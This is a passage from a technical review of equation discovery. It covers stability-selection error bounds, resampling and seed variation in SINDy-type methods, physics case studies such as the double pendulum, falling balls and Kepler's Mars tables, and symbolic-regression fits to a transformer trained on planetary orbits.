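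A selector that keeps 5 of 50 terms, and does no worse than guessing, keeps any given false term with a probability of at most 0.1. Two halves of the data therefore both keep it with a probability of at most $0.1^2=0.01$. A term that passes the 90% threshold is missing from at most 10% of the halves, so both halves must keep it in at least 80% of the splits. For a false term, the share of splits in which both halves keep it averages at most 0.01, so it can reach 0.8 in at most $0.01/0.8$, or 1.25%, of experiments. Over 50 terms, the expected number of false terms that pass is therefore at most 0.625.

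The proof assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that the selector does no worse than guessing, and that the false terms are *exchangeable*, meaning that the selector is equally likely to select any of them. Exchangeability fails if, for example, only one false term is correlated with a true term. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than they would like, though the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

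The bound is of little use for small libraries. The OpenEuroLLM team kept six of the eight terms in its learning-rate library. With $q=6$ and $\pi=0.9$, the limit would be 5.6 false terms. The selector would have to keep only two terms on average to bring the limit back to 0.625.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumptions about exchangeability and guessing. They draw the half-samples in pairs that have no points in common, and they bound a different quantity. Call a term *rarely selected* if the selector keeps it from a half-sample with a probability of at most $\theta$. Then

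$$E(\text{rarely selected terms retained})\le\frac{\theta}{2\pi-1}\,E(\text{rarely selected terms kept from one half-sample}).$$

With $\theta=q/p=0.1$ and at most five terms on the right-hand side, the bound is again 0.625, and it holds even with a single pair of half-samples. If the share of pairs in which both halves keep a term also has a single-peaked distribution, the bound with 50 pairs falls to 0.22.

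This bound does not cover false terms that the selector keeps most of the time. Shah and Samworth accept this limitation because resampling can only estimate how often a selector picks a term. Whether frequently picked terms are true depends on the selector, the library and the data.

### Use in equation discovery

Maddu, Cheeseman and colleagues (2019), in *Stability selection enables robust learning of partial differential equations*, applied the procedure to quantities that vary over space and time, such as the velocity of a fluid. The library for such equations includes spatial derivatives, written with subscripts, so $u_{xx}$ is the second derivative of $u$ with respect to $x$. They drew 250 half-samples and retained terms whose share exceeded 0.8 at the smallest of 20 penalties. Their method found the right terms at every noise level they tested for these three equations:

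| Simulated equation | Terms in library | Data points | Highest noise (relative to spread of data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (a simplified fluid) | 19 | 250 | 5% |
| Vorticity transport (rotation in a fluid) | 48 | 500 | 6% |
| Gray–Scott, first of two reacting chemicals | 69 | 400 | 6% |

For the second Gray–Scott chemical, the method found the reaction terms but could not recover the whole equation, because this chemical diffuses very slowly. The results also depended heavily on the selector. Those in the table come from iterative hard thresholding, which alternates between taking small steps towards the least-squares fit and deleting small coefficients. When Maddu and colleagues instead used a thresholded regression closer to SINDy's, stability selection retained many false terms for the Burgers equation, even with less than 2% noise.

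They also analysed microscope images of a worm embryo in which two groups of proteins move to opposite ends of the cell. The stable terms described each group inhibiting the other, which biochemists had already established. The selected law had no term for the flow of the cell's outer layer, although earlier experiments had shown that this flow can trigger the separation. Formulas that included flow and diffusion were unstable because they changed with the number of data points. In simulation, the stable law reproduced the sizes of the protein regions but got the timing wrong for one group. Maddu and colleagues attribute this error to the missing flow, so an unstable term may still belong in the law.

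In a later paper, *Learning physically consistent mathematical models from data using group sparsity* (2020), Maddu, Cheeseman and colleagues applied stability selection to groups of terms. A reaction that uses up one protein has to produce another, so its terms must enter both proteins' equations or neither. They set the threshold at 0.8 and used the error bound to choose a penalty that allows one expected false selection.

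N'guessan and Kim (2026), in *EqOD*, combine stability selection with a symmetry test. Their program starts with ten terms and tests whether the motion obeys the same law for an observer moving at constant speed. If it does, the program removes $u$, $u^2$ and $u^3$, which a law with this symmetry cannot contain as separate terms. Otherwise, it runs stability selection with 50 half-samples and a threshold of 0.5. A final lasso then chooses among the remaining terms.

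N'guessan and Kim compared EqOD with the same lasso on the full library, for eight equations at four noise levels. The score was F1, which is 1 if the selected terms are exactly right and 0 if none are. EqOD was clearly better in 7 of the 32 cases and clearly worse in none. Stability selection accounts for only three of these improvements, all on the heat equation, which has a single true term. On that equation at 20% noise, EqOD scored 1.000 and the plain lasso 0.475. The other four improvements came from symmetry. When N'guessan and Kim also tried stability selection after the symmetry step, it sometimes deleted a true term from an equation for shallow-water waves.

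The error bound is also undefined at a threshold of 0.5, because it divides by $2\pi-1$, which is then zero. The smallest share that passes is 26 out of 50, or 0.52. If the selector keeps two terms on average, the bound at that share is $4/(0.04\times10)=10$ false terms, as many as the library contains. N'guessan and Kim use the bound only as guidance and say that guarantees for correlated libraries of this kind remain an open problem.

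### What an inclusion frequency measures

The most common version of SINDy with resampling is *Ensemble-SINDy* (Fasel, Kutz and colleagues, 2021). It runs SINDy on bootstrap resamples, each containing about 63% of the original rows, then averages the coefficients and deletes terms that appear in too few of the resulting formulas. Fasel and colleagues used it to recover partial differential equations from data with more than twice as much noise as earlier work had reported, and to obtain a standard predator–prey model from yearly counts of lynx and hare pelts between 1900 and 1920.

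A term's "inclusion probability" is the share of formulas fitted to resampled data that contain it. *How Low Can You Go?* (2026) uses ensembles of such formulas to measure uncertainty. In simulations, *Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery* (2023) found that selecting terms by inclusion probability worked consistently across noise levels and numbers of true terms. But inclusion probability is not the probability that a term is true, because every resample can repeat chance patterns in the original data.

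In the earlier library of 20 useless, uncorrelated terms, the largest estimate is typically 2.12 standard errors from zero, which passes the cut-off of 1.96. Resampled estimates scatter around 2.12 rather than zero, so this useless term appears in about 56% of the resamples. Any term whose original estimate passed the test appears in more than half of the resamples. A threshold of 0.5 therefore keeps at least one false term in 64% of experiments, the same rate as a single test without resampling. Raising the threshold to 0.8 has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.80 standard errors, and reduces the 64% to about 10%. A researcher could get the same improvement by applying the stricter cut-off to the original estimates. Islam and colleagues also found calibration problems in the confidence intervals from such ensembles when they compared them with PSI-SINDy.

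### Varying the seed or the library

Resampling varies only the data, but the selected law may also depend on the random seed of the search and on the candidate library. A claim that a formula is stable therefore means little unless the researcher says which of these they varied.

Changing the seed while keeping the data fixed tests whether the search is reliable. The lasso and ordinary SINDy involve no randomness, so they return the same formula every time, whether or not it is correct. Searches over whole expressions can return different formulas from run to run. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose terms. Their program fits a weighted sum of these terms, calculates how much the validation error would rise without each one, and keeps the six most useful. They ran it with 25 seeds on data simulated from known equations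 for lung tumours treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy. In the table, $x$ is the tumour's volume, $C$ the drug concentration, $u$ the drug dose and $d$ the radiation dose.

| Term | In the true equations? | Seeds that found it (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Yes | 25 |
| $xd$ | Yes | 25 |
| $uC$ | Yes | 24 |
| $u$ | Yes | 21 |
| $\sqrt x$ | No | 13 |
| $\log x$ | No | 12 |
| $x\log x$ | Yes | 12 |
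| $x$ | Yes | 12 |
| $xd^2$ | Yes | 0 |

The four most frequent terms appeared in 84–100% of seeds, and all four are true. For the tumour's growth, though, a majority vote would pick the false term $\sqrt x$ over the true term $x\log x$. The 12 seeds that found both true growth terms had validation errors below 0.001, while the other 13 had errors of about 0.023. When seeds disagree like this, some searches have stopped at an inferior formula, so a researcher should compare their errors instead of counting votes.

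With all 25 seeds, the selected law omitted $xd^2$, the term for the additional killing of tumour cells at high radiation doses, and so had the wrong form. Saveliev and colleagues call the term's contribution negligible at the simulated doses, but from the coefficients they give, it is a fifth as large as the $xd$ term at the highest dose.

Changing the library between runs tests whether a term is still selected when the other candidate terms change. One version of Ensemble-SINDy gives each run a random subset of the terms, and *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) draws random subsets of both terms and data. The share of runs that select a term then needs a different threshold. If each run gets half of the library, even a term selected every time it is available will appear in only about 50% of the runs.

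Saveliev and colleagues varied the random seed, the data and the input variables in a study of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Their formulas suggested that methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, makes the enzyme pause less. This result appeared with 7 of 10 seeds on the original data, 6 of 10 on an independent biological replicate, and 8 of 10 when each search used a random subset of 100 input variables. Two of these shares are below the usual threshold of 0.8. When the researchers treated cells with a drug that removes methylation, pausing increased, as the formulas predicted. This experiment is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than any of the shares, but it does not test the form of the equation.

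### How similar terms split the vote

Suppose a library for a network's loss contains the logarithm of the parameter count both with and without embedding parameters. For large networks the two columns are almost identical, so the lasso keeps only one, and which one depends on small differences in the noise. Over 100 half-samples, it might keep the count with embeddings 52 times and the one without them 48 times. Neither reaches a threshold of 0.8, so stability selection returns a law in which loss does not depend on size, although all 100 fits included size.

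Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens with the lasso when the data contain two equally good noisy copies of a hidden variable. With ten copies, each one's share tends towards 10%. They simulated 200 observations of ten such copies, ten weaker variables that also affected the outcome, and 80 useless ones. Each copy alone predicted the outcome better than any of the other variables, but the copies had lower shares than many of the weaker variables. Stability selection therefore predicted worse than the plain lasso for most sizes of formula.

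One remedy is to count how often the selector keeps at least one member of a group of similar terms. In the example with parameter counts, it does so in 100% of resamples. This establishes that size belongs in the law, but not which way of counting parameters is right. The researcher also has to know or estimate the groups beforehand.

### False terms that pass every time

In the earlier example, a sine was measured at 100 points over a full period, with noise of 0.1 and a library of only $x$ and $x^3$. In a half-sample of 50 points, the coefficient of $x^3$ is about 25 standard errors from zero. Practically every half-sample will therefore include the cubic term, giving it a share of 100%, although the true law is a sine. Du, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-constrained robust learning of open-form partial differential equations*, choose among candidate equations partly by how little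 their coefficients vary across resamples. That check would not reveal the problem here either, because the cubic coefficient would vary by less than 5%.

A false term can also be selected every time even when the library contains the right terms. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two uncorrelated terms, $x_1+x_2$, and a false term $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. If all three are scaled to the same length, $x_3$ is more strongly correlated with the outcome than either true term, because its correlations with the two add up. The lasso therefore selects $x_3$ first and keeps it at every smaller penalty. With enough data, this happens in every half-sample, so collecting more data does not help.

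Meinshausen and Bühlmann developed the *randomised lasso* for such cases. It gives each term a random penalty in each run, so a false term is sometimes penalised more heavily than the true terms it resembles. If each term's penalty doubles with a probability of one half, the share of runs that select $x_3$ falls from 100% to about 62%, while both true terms can still reach 100% at small penalties. A threshold of 80% then selects only the true terms. This works only because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can replace $x_3$. In the sine example, the library contains no correct term to replace the cubic.

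A selection error may recur even when each run uses completely new data. One of N'guessan and Kim's test equations, $u_t=0.01u_{xx}+u-u^2$, describes a population that grows and slowly spreads. They ran EqOD on it ten times, with new simulated trajectories each time. Without noise, the F1 score was 0.444 in all ten runs. Since the equation has three true terms, EqOD must have selected two of them and four false ones in each run to get that score. N'guessan and Kim attribute the failure to the small coefficient of $u_{xx}$, which made the term too hard to detect at the spatial resolution of their data.

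### Many points from one training campaign

The code, text and tuning habits of a training campaign can affect every resample in the same way, as can the shared seed of the OpenEuroLLM runs. Suppose a coefficient averages zero across campaigns with a standard deviation of 3 units, and noise within a campaign adds an error of 1 unit. If a team estimates the coefficient at 4 units and its selector keeps estimates above 2 units in magnitude, the team will find the term in about 98% of its resamples. A new campaign would find the term with the same sign only 26% of the time.

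The error bound fails for the same reason. Its derivation squares the probability of keeping a false term because it treats the two halves of the data as independent. If each of 50 false terms looks real in one campaign out of ten because of some peculiarity of that campaign, the selector keeps five on average, and the bound at $\pi=0.9$ is still 0.625 expected false terms. But both halves of a campaign's data share its peculiarities and always select the same false terms, so on average all five pass.

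Maddu and colleagues likewise drew all their half-samples for each simulated equation from a single simulation. Their results show that the selected terms did not depend on which points they sampled from it, but not that another starting state would have given the same terms.

The solution is to repeat whole campaigns and treat each one as a single observation. If the 50 false terms behave independently from one campaign to the next, each has a $0.1^3$ chance of appearing in all three of three campaigns, and the expected number that do is 0.05. Three small campaigns that agree would therefore be better evidence than any number of resamples from a large one, provided they do not share the seed, text or tuning method that caused the peculiarity.

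## Failures and successes of equation discovery in physics

Physicists can compare a law that a search selects from measurements of a pendulum or a planet with one they already trust for other reasons. Nobody can yet do this for a neural network's loss, so physics is the best place to see how often such searches find the right law and how much help they need.

### Conservation laws from a pendulum

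In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) used symbolic regression to look for conserved quantities, which are combinations of variables, such as energy, that stay constant as a system moves. They tracked cars on springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which can move chaotically. The program built formulas from addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. For the double pendulum, it found the formula for energy in about 30 hours on 32 processor cores. Schmidt and Lipson say it did so "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

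Searching only for formulas that stay constant would fail, because $\sin^2x+\cos^2x$ is constant whatever the pendulum does. The algorithm therefore scored each formula $f$ on whether it predicts how one variable changes relative to another. The data give the ratio $dx/dy$ along the path, and the derivatives of $f$ give a prediction of it. The score is zero if the two agree everywhere and negative otherwise.

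With more than two variables, the published score calculates the prediction as

$$\frac{f_y+R\,f_x}{f_x+f_y/R},$$

where $R$ is the measured ratio $dx/dy$, and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the ordinary partial derivatives of $f$. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that this score is the same for every formula. Multiplying the denominator by $R$ gives the numerator:

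$$R\left(f_x+\frac{f_y}{R}\right)=f_y+R\,f_x.$$

The prediction is therefore always $R$, the measured value used to compute it. For example, if $R=3$, the meaningless formula $f=x+y$ predicts $(1+3)/(1+\frac13)=3$. Schmidt and Lipson did this calculation for the double pendulum's energy and took the agreement as confirmation, but any formula would have agreed.

A score that is the same for every formula cannot guide a search, so the program must have used a different one. Hillar and Sommer suggest that it used ordinary partial derivatives and looked for formulas that make

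$$\frac{f_y}{f_x}\pm R$$

close to zero. Take a unit mass on a spring, with position $x$, velocity $y=v$ and acceleration $-kx$. With the plus sign, $v^2+kx^2$ gives exactly zero, and this is twice the energy. With the minus sign, $v^2-kx^2$ does. This is twice the Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Hillar and Sommer point out that the plus condition follows from Hamilton's equations, a general form of the laws of mechanics, and that the minus condition amounts to Newton's second law when kinetic energy has its usual form. They conclude that the score already contained the physics that the program was supposed to discover.

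Their argument is stronger for the minus sign than for the plus sign. With one position and one velocity, the plus condition requires only that $f$ does not change over time, which is true of a conserved quantity in any system, mechanical or not. The minus condition has no such general interpretation. The supplement to the original paper also reports that Schmidt and Lipson changed the signs to vary the type of law they were searching for. Yet it presents two pendulum laws as the same when, as printed, they differ by a sign. With angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the pendulum's energy law is $\omega^2-19.6\cos\theta$. Without cosine as a building block, the program returned $\omega^2-19.6\sin(\theta-1.571)$. This equals $\omega^2+19.6\cos\theta$, which is the Lagrangian and is not conserved.

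*Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. They had written an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and a bibliography of genetic programming lists a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. The proof is a few lines of algebra and easy to check. It refutes the published description of the method, but the program may still have found the laws using another score. *AI Feynman* (2019), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, rates Schmidt and Lipson's algorithm as by far the most successful symbolic regression method before its own.

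The claim of no prior knowledge also has problems unrelated to the score. Schmidt and Lipson report that the variables they supplied influenced which laws the search found. It found that the pendulum moves in a circle when given only positions, energy laws when given velocities, and equations of motion when given accelerations. The data also mattered. The search settled on conservation of angular momentum when given only fast, chaotic motion of the double pendulum, where that law is roughly true because gravity has little effect. It returned small-angle approximations when given only slow swings, and found the exact energy law only when the two kinds of data were combined. Each search ended with a list of about ten formulas, from which Schmidt and Lipson picked the final one by hand.

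### Falling balls

In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) applied SINDy to a seemingly easier problem, the motion of falling balls. They analysed films of ten balls, each dropped twice from a bridge in Vancouver, falling about 35 metres. A hand-held iPad recorded 15 frames per second, which gave about 49 height measurements per fall. They smoothed the heights, differentiated them twice to get accelerations, and ran SINDy with a library of all ten polynomial terms in height $x$ and velocity $v$ up to the third degree. The right answer is an acceleration of −9.8 metres per second squared plus a term for air drag.

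The selected law depended heavily on the threshold. For the tennis ball's first drop, SINDy returned:

| Threshold | Selected law for the acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2 | $-7.63$ |
| 0.1 | $-14.87+0.108x-0.291v$ |
| 0.005 | $-6.11-0.072x+0.088v-0.006xv$ |
| 0.0035 | $14.80-0.696x+0.704v-0.018xv+0.004x^2-0.007v^2$ |

None of the constants is close to −9.8, and the last one has the wrong sign. When de Silva and colleagues fitted each ball separately with a single threshold, most of the laws contained a false dependence on height, and two had no drag.

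They then required all ten balls to share the same terms, while allowing each ball its own coefficients. This removed the height term and left a constant and a term in $v$. Five of the ten balls gave these laws:

| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | $-9.34+0.05v$ | $-9.44-0.03v$ |
| Baseball | $-8.51+0.14v$ | $-7.56+0.14v$ |
| Volleyball | $-8.11-0.08v$ | $-9.64-0.23v$ |
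| Blue basketball | $-6.71+0.15v$ | $-7.50+0.07v$ |
| Whiffle ball 2 (plastic with slits) | $-9.81-0.56v$ | $-9.79-0.48v$ |

A falling ball has negative velocity, so drag requires a negative coefficient on $v$. A positive coefficient would mean that the air pushes the ball down. Under the first law for the blue basketball, its downward acceleration is 6.7 metres per second squared on release and rises to 10.5 at a speed of 25 metres per second, which is more than gravity could produce.

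The equations for the balls now have the same form, but they do not give a single law because the fitted constant for gravity differs from ball to ball. Averaging does not solve this, since the mean of all 20 constants is −8.5 m/s² and the true value is about −9.8 m/s². De Silva and colleagues explain that, for some balls, the effect of drag on the path was not much larger than the measurement error. SINDy therefore had little information for separating drag from gravity.

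The laws still predicted fairly well. De Silva and colleagues fitted each ball's law to one drop and used it to predict the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other drop. Adding a term in $v$ to a constant acceleration reduced the error considerably, and adding $v^2$ as well made little difference. But when they extended the predictions to 15 seconds, formulas that had fitted the same fall well began to give different heights after six or seven seconds.

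Better measurements would not have been enough, as their noise-free simulations show. SINDy recovered a constant acceleration exactly, and it returned $-9.786-0.499v$ when the true law was $-9.8-0.5v$. They also simulated realistic drag, which is proportional to $v^2$ times a coefficient that depends on speed through fractions and powers absent from the library. With a threshold of 0.1, SINDy selected a constant acceleration of $-6.345$, which omits the drag term and compensates by making gravity 35% too weak.

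With a threshold of 0.004, the selected law was $-9.810-0.005v+0.17v^2$. The quadratic term's positive sign is right, although De Silva and colleagues call the term nonphysical. They measure height upwards, drag on a falling ball also points upwards, and their drag equation has a positive sign. The term's size looks wrong, however. With a coefficient of 0.17, drag would balance gravity at 7.6 metres per second, yet an average acceleration of 6.3 metres per second squared over the 3.3-second simulation brings the ball to about 21 metres per second. A coefficient of 0.017 would produce that average, so 0.17 is probably a misprint.

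If so, the low threshold gave nearly the right law, and the high threshold wrongly deleted the $0.017v^2$ term, which at 20 metres per second is 6.8, more than two thirds of gravity. SINDy dropped the term because its coefficient is small in these units. The bead's law depended on whether lengths were in centimetres or millimetres for the same reason.

In further simulations with realistic drag, SINDy did not select $v^2$ even when de Silva and colleagues lengthened the fall, measured more often or made the air denser. It adjusted gravity and the linear drag term instead. Realistic and linear drag can be very hard to tell apart from a ball's path. A simulated tennis ball with realistic drag falls much like one with linear drag and a gravity of 12.7.

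Galileo rolled balls down ramps, where they move slowly enough that air resistance hardly matters. De Silva and colleagues note that someone has to suspect air resistance before designing an experiment to reduce it. They argue that an algorithm working only from the bridge data would arrive at Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster.

### The orbit of Mars

Kepler's first law says that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning From Data to Mars and Beyond with AI Feynman*, tried to recover it from Kepler's 1627 Rudolphine tables. AI Feynman uses a neural network to look for simplifying properties such as symmetry, splits the problem into smaller ones, and searches for a formula for each. The input was the angle $\theta$ of Mars around the Sun, and the output was its distance $r$ from the Sun, in units of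 the Earth's distance.

With no further help, the program returned polynomials and other functions of $\theta$, none of them an ellipse. Removing exponentials and logarithms from the search, because these make no sense for quantities with physical units, did not help by itself. The program found the ellipse only after Khoo and colleagues replaced $\theta$ with its sine and cosine:

$$r=\frac{1}{0.6624-0.0613\cos\theta}.$$

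This corresponds to an eccentricity of 0.0925 and an average of the nearest and farthest distances of 1.523. The modern values are 0.0934 and 1.524.

The program's most accurate formula raised the denominator to the power 1.0013 instead of 1. This change compensated for a slightly wrong constant and is not evidence that the orbit deviates from an ellipse. It has the same effect as increasing all the distances by about 0.05%, which brings them into line with an ellipse that Khoo and colleagues fitted directly.

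The program also had help beyond the sine and cosine, because Kepler evidently calculated the tables from an ellipse, which he had published in 1609. Khoo and colleagues say that the tables assume only a flat orbit around the Sun. But the rows are spaced at whole degrees of the eccentric anomaly $E$, an angle that astronomers use to construct an ellipse. Six of the distances that Khoo and colleagues reproduce, for $E$ from 60 to 62 and from 90 to 92 degrees, also match $1.5235+0.14115\cos E$, the equation of an ellipse, to within about one unit in the fifth decimal place. AI Feynman was therefore recovering a formula from numbers calculated with that formula, with only rounding errors as noise.

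Using positions as seen from the Earth removes some of this help. In *Celestial Machine Learning*, Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023) took such positions for 1601 and 1602 from a NASA database and had the program compare views centred on the Sun, the Earth and Mars. One of the formulas for the distance between Mars and the Sun was $r=\sqrt{x^2+1.178y^2}$, where $x$ and $y$ are coordinates of Mars relative to the Sun. This is closer to Pythagoras's theorem than to the equation of an ellipse, although they consider it similar to the latter. Because the orbit is flat, a multiple of $y$ can replace the third coordinate, so the formula would hold roughly for an orbit of any shape in that plane.

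Another formula set the distance equal to a constant divided by an apparent width in the sky. It fitted far better than the others, but the researchers had calculated the distances from apparent widths, and the constant is twice the product of the conversion factors they used. A search can thus return a definition or a data-processing step as if it were a law of nature.

### The Titius–Bode rule

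A formula can also pass real forecasts and still be wrong. Schmidt and Lipson mention that many published "invariant" quantities turned out to be coincidences, and astronomy has a famous formula of this kind. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed a pattern in the distances of the six known planets from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it widely known from 1772. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule is

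$$a=0.4+0.3\times2^n,$$

with $n=0$ for Venus, 1 for the Earth, and so on outwards. Mercury gets 0.4 alone.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Known when Titius wrote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | Yes |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | No (found 1801) |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | Yes |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | Yes |
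| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | No (found 1781) |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | No (found 1846) |

The Titius-Bode rule for planetary distances has three constants, a special case for Mercury and an empty position between Mars and Jupiter, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit six distances. Yet when William Herschel discovered Uranus, its distance was within about 2% of the rule's prediction, and Giuseppe Piazzi then found Ceres in the empty position. The rule's prediction for Neptune's distance is 29% too high.

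The early successes of Titius's formula were weaker evidence than they looked. Doubling Saturn's distance from the Sun gives 19.1 AU, which is closer to Uranus's actual distance than the formula's prediction, so the discovery of Uranus did not favour the formula over doubling. The discovery of Ceres is stronger evidence, but Ceres is the largest of many asteroids, most of which lie between about 2.1 and 3.3 AU. Nobody knew of a mechanism that required the formula, so astronomers had no reason to expect it to hold for the next planet.

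### What the successes share

In the successful searches, people had already chosen variables in which the law is short. Schmidt and Lipson converted camera coordinates to angles before searching for the double pendulum's energy, and Khoo and colleagues had to supply $\cos\theta$ as an input before the program could find the ellipse. Knowledge of symmetries and units similarly helps by ruling out much of the library before the data are used. The team that recovered the law of gravity from a trained network (described in the next section) also built in known physics. *AI-Aristotle*, a paper on filling gaps in partly known biological equations, likewise says that SINDy works better when existing knowledge constrains the form of the law.

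Low noise matters too. Schmidt and Lipson needed only about a tenth of the computation when they replaced the measurements of their two hardest systems with noise-free simulations. As with the noise limit described earlier, the effect of noise depends on its size relative to the gap between rival laws. The bridge data were too poor to separate gravity from the drag on a basketball.

New data test a formula best when they differ in kind from the data used to find it. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, which applies SINDy to variables learned by a network, says that accurate long-term forecasts validate the discovered physics. But such forecasts mostly continue the motion the formula was fitted to, and the history of the Titius–Bode rule shows that a wrong formula can keep passing that kind of test for a long time.

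Schmidt and Lipson ran a more demanding test on the double pendulum. They simulated 100 of them with random masses and lengths, refitted the coefficients of the selected law to each, and searched for formulas relating those coefficients to the masses and lengths. The coefficients varied as expected from mechanics, and the only physical constant left was 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity. The falling-ball laws failed a much easier version of this test, since the gravitational acceleration in the volleyball's law changed from 8.11 to 9.64 between two drops from the same bridge.

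## Formulas fitted to the outputs of a trained network

Researchers also record a trained network's outputs for many inputs and search for a short formula that reproduces them, hoping to learn what the network computes. The correct formula is usually unknown, but simulated planets make a good test case because a network that has learned the physics should follow Newton's law of gravity.

### Five force laws from one network

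Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planetary orbits. The network had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bands. The network's predictions of positions in new solar systems had an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999.

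They then tested whether the network had learned that the force on a planet is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's mass and $r$ the distance between them. The network's outputs were positions, so they *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They collected its predictions at 1,000 test points and ran PySR on them, with the two masses and the distance as inputs and sums, products, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals as building blocks. They did this for five samples of points and got five different laws.

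| Sample | Selected law, up to a constant factor | Behaviour over the simulated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ | The first factor rises with distance and falls with the star's mass |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | Stays at 0.5403 |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | Swings between 0.54 and 1 with tiny changes in the planet's mass |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | Negative about half the time |
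| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | Goes up and down about 47 times between the lightest and heaviest star |

The last column assumes that PySR received the masses in the simulation's units, in which planets range from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ solar masses and stars from 0.5 to 5. Under that assumption, the second law is effectively constant. PySR's usual selection rule can never return a plain constant, as an earlier section explained. In the fourth law, changing the mass of a typical planet by 0.003% is enough to reverse the sign of the force.

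Vafa and colleagues do not report how well any of these formulas fits. Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether, so the fits can hardly be good if the network's predictions resemble real forces.

The control was an *oracle*, a predictor with access to the true state of each system, including the masses. For each test point, it found the two most similar states in the training data and used their forces. With the same settings, PySR returned Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. So 1,000 points and this search are enough to find the law when the predictions follow it closely, and the transformer's predictions evidently did not follow it closely.

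A test without symbolic regression supported the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the system's state. The network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

### Several laws or none

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, each sample, which they call a different galaxy, is a random draw from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. If the network followed one law in half of the test set and another law in the other half, almost every sample of 1,000 points would contain between 470 and 530 points from each half. PySR therefore performed nearly the same task five times, so the differences between its answers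 are not evidence that the network changes laws between samples.

Another explanation is that the network's predictions are not a function of $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ alone. A transformer's output can depend on anything in its input, including the orientation of the orbit. PySR would still return a formula, because it always returns the best of the expressions it has tried. This is the missing-variable problem again, but here the missing variables affect the network's calculation and have no role in the physics.

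One could tell the two explanations apart by fitting a flexible predictor, such as nearest neighbours, to the network's outputs using only the three variables, and testing it on held-out points. If the predictor explains little of the variation, the three variables do not determine the outputs, and no formula built from them can describe the network well. If it explains nearly all of the variation, there is a function to find and PySR missed it. To support the claim of several laws, one would then also have to sort the systems by a property such as the star's mass, and show that each group has a formula that holds for new points in that group and fails in the others. Vafa and colleagues report neither test.

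The network might also follow Newton's law roughly, with errors large enough to prevent the search from finding it. Planet masses in the simulation vary by a factor of 10,000 and squared distances by a factor of about 20,000, so forces can vary by a factor of more than 100 million. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, and an error that is negligible for the strongest forces would be much larger than most of the other forces. One could check this by adding noise to the true forces until they are as inaccurate as the network's predictions, then seeing whether PySR still finds Newton's law. The oracle's predictions were probably much more accurate than the network's, so the published control does not rule this out.

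The oracle also knew the masses, which the transformer had to infer. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel, so a light planet's orbit barely depends on its mass. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Anyone who knows the inverse-square law needs only one of them, because the force at twice the distance is a quarter as large. But the network had to store these values for 1,000 systems in its weights, so the task was partly a test of memory.

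Hidden masses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a variant with two bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, PySR returned $m_1/e^r$. This law correctly grows with one mass and shrinks with distance, but it is still wrong.

### Reading the force without retraining

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the five laws may describe damage caused by fine-tuning. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal activations that researchers fit to some quantity without changing the network. In new systems, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so much of the correlation depended on the network's computation. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions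 had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information a network contains, but it is less clear that this explains the five laws. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. The star's mass was constant when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on our own solar system, but the five laws came from a later round with stars of many masses.

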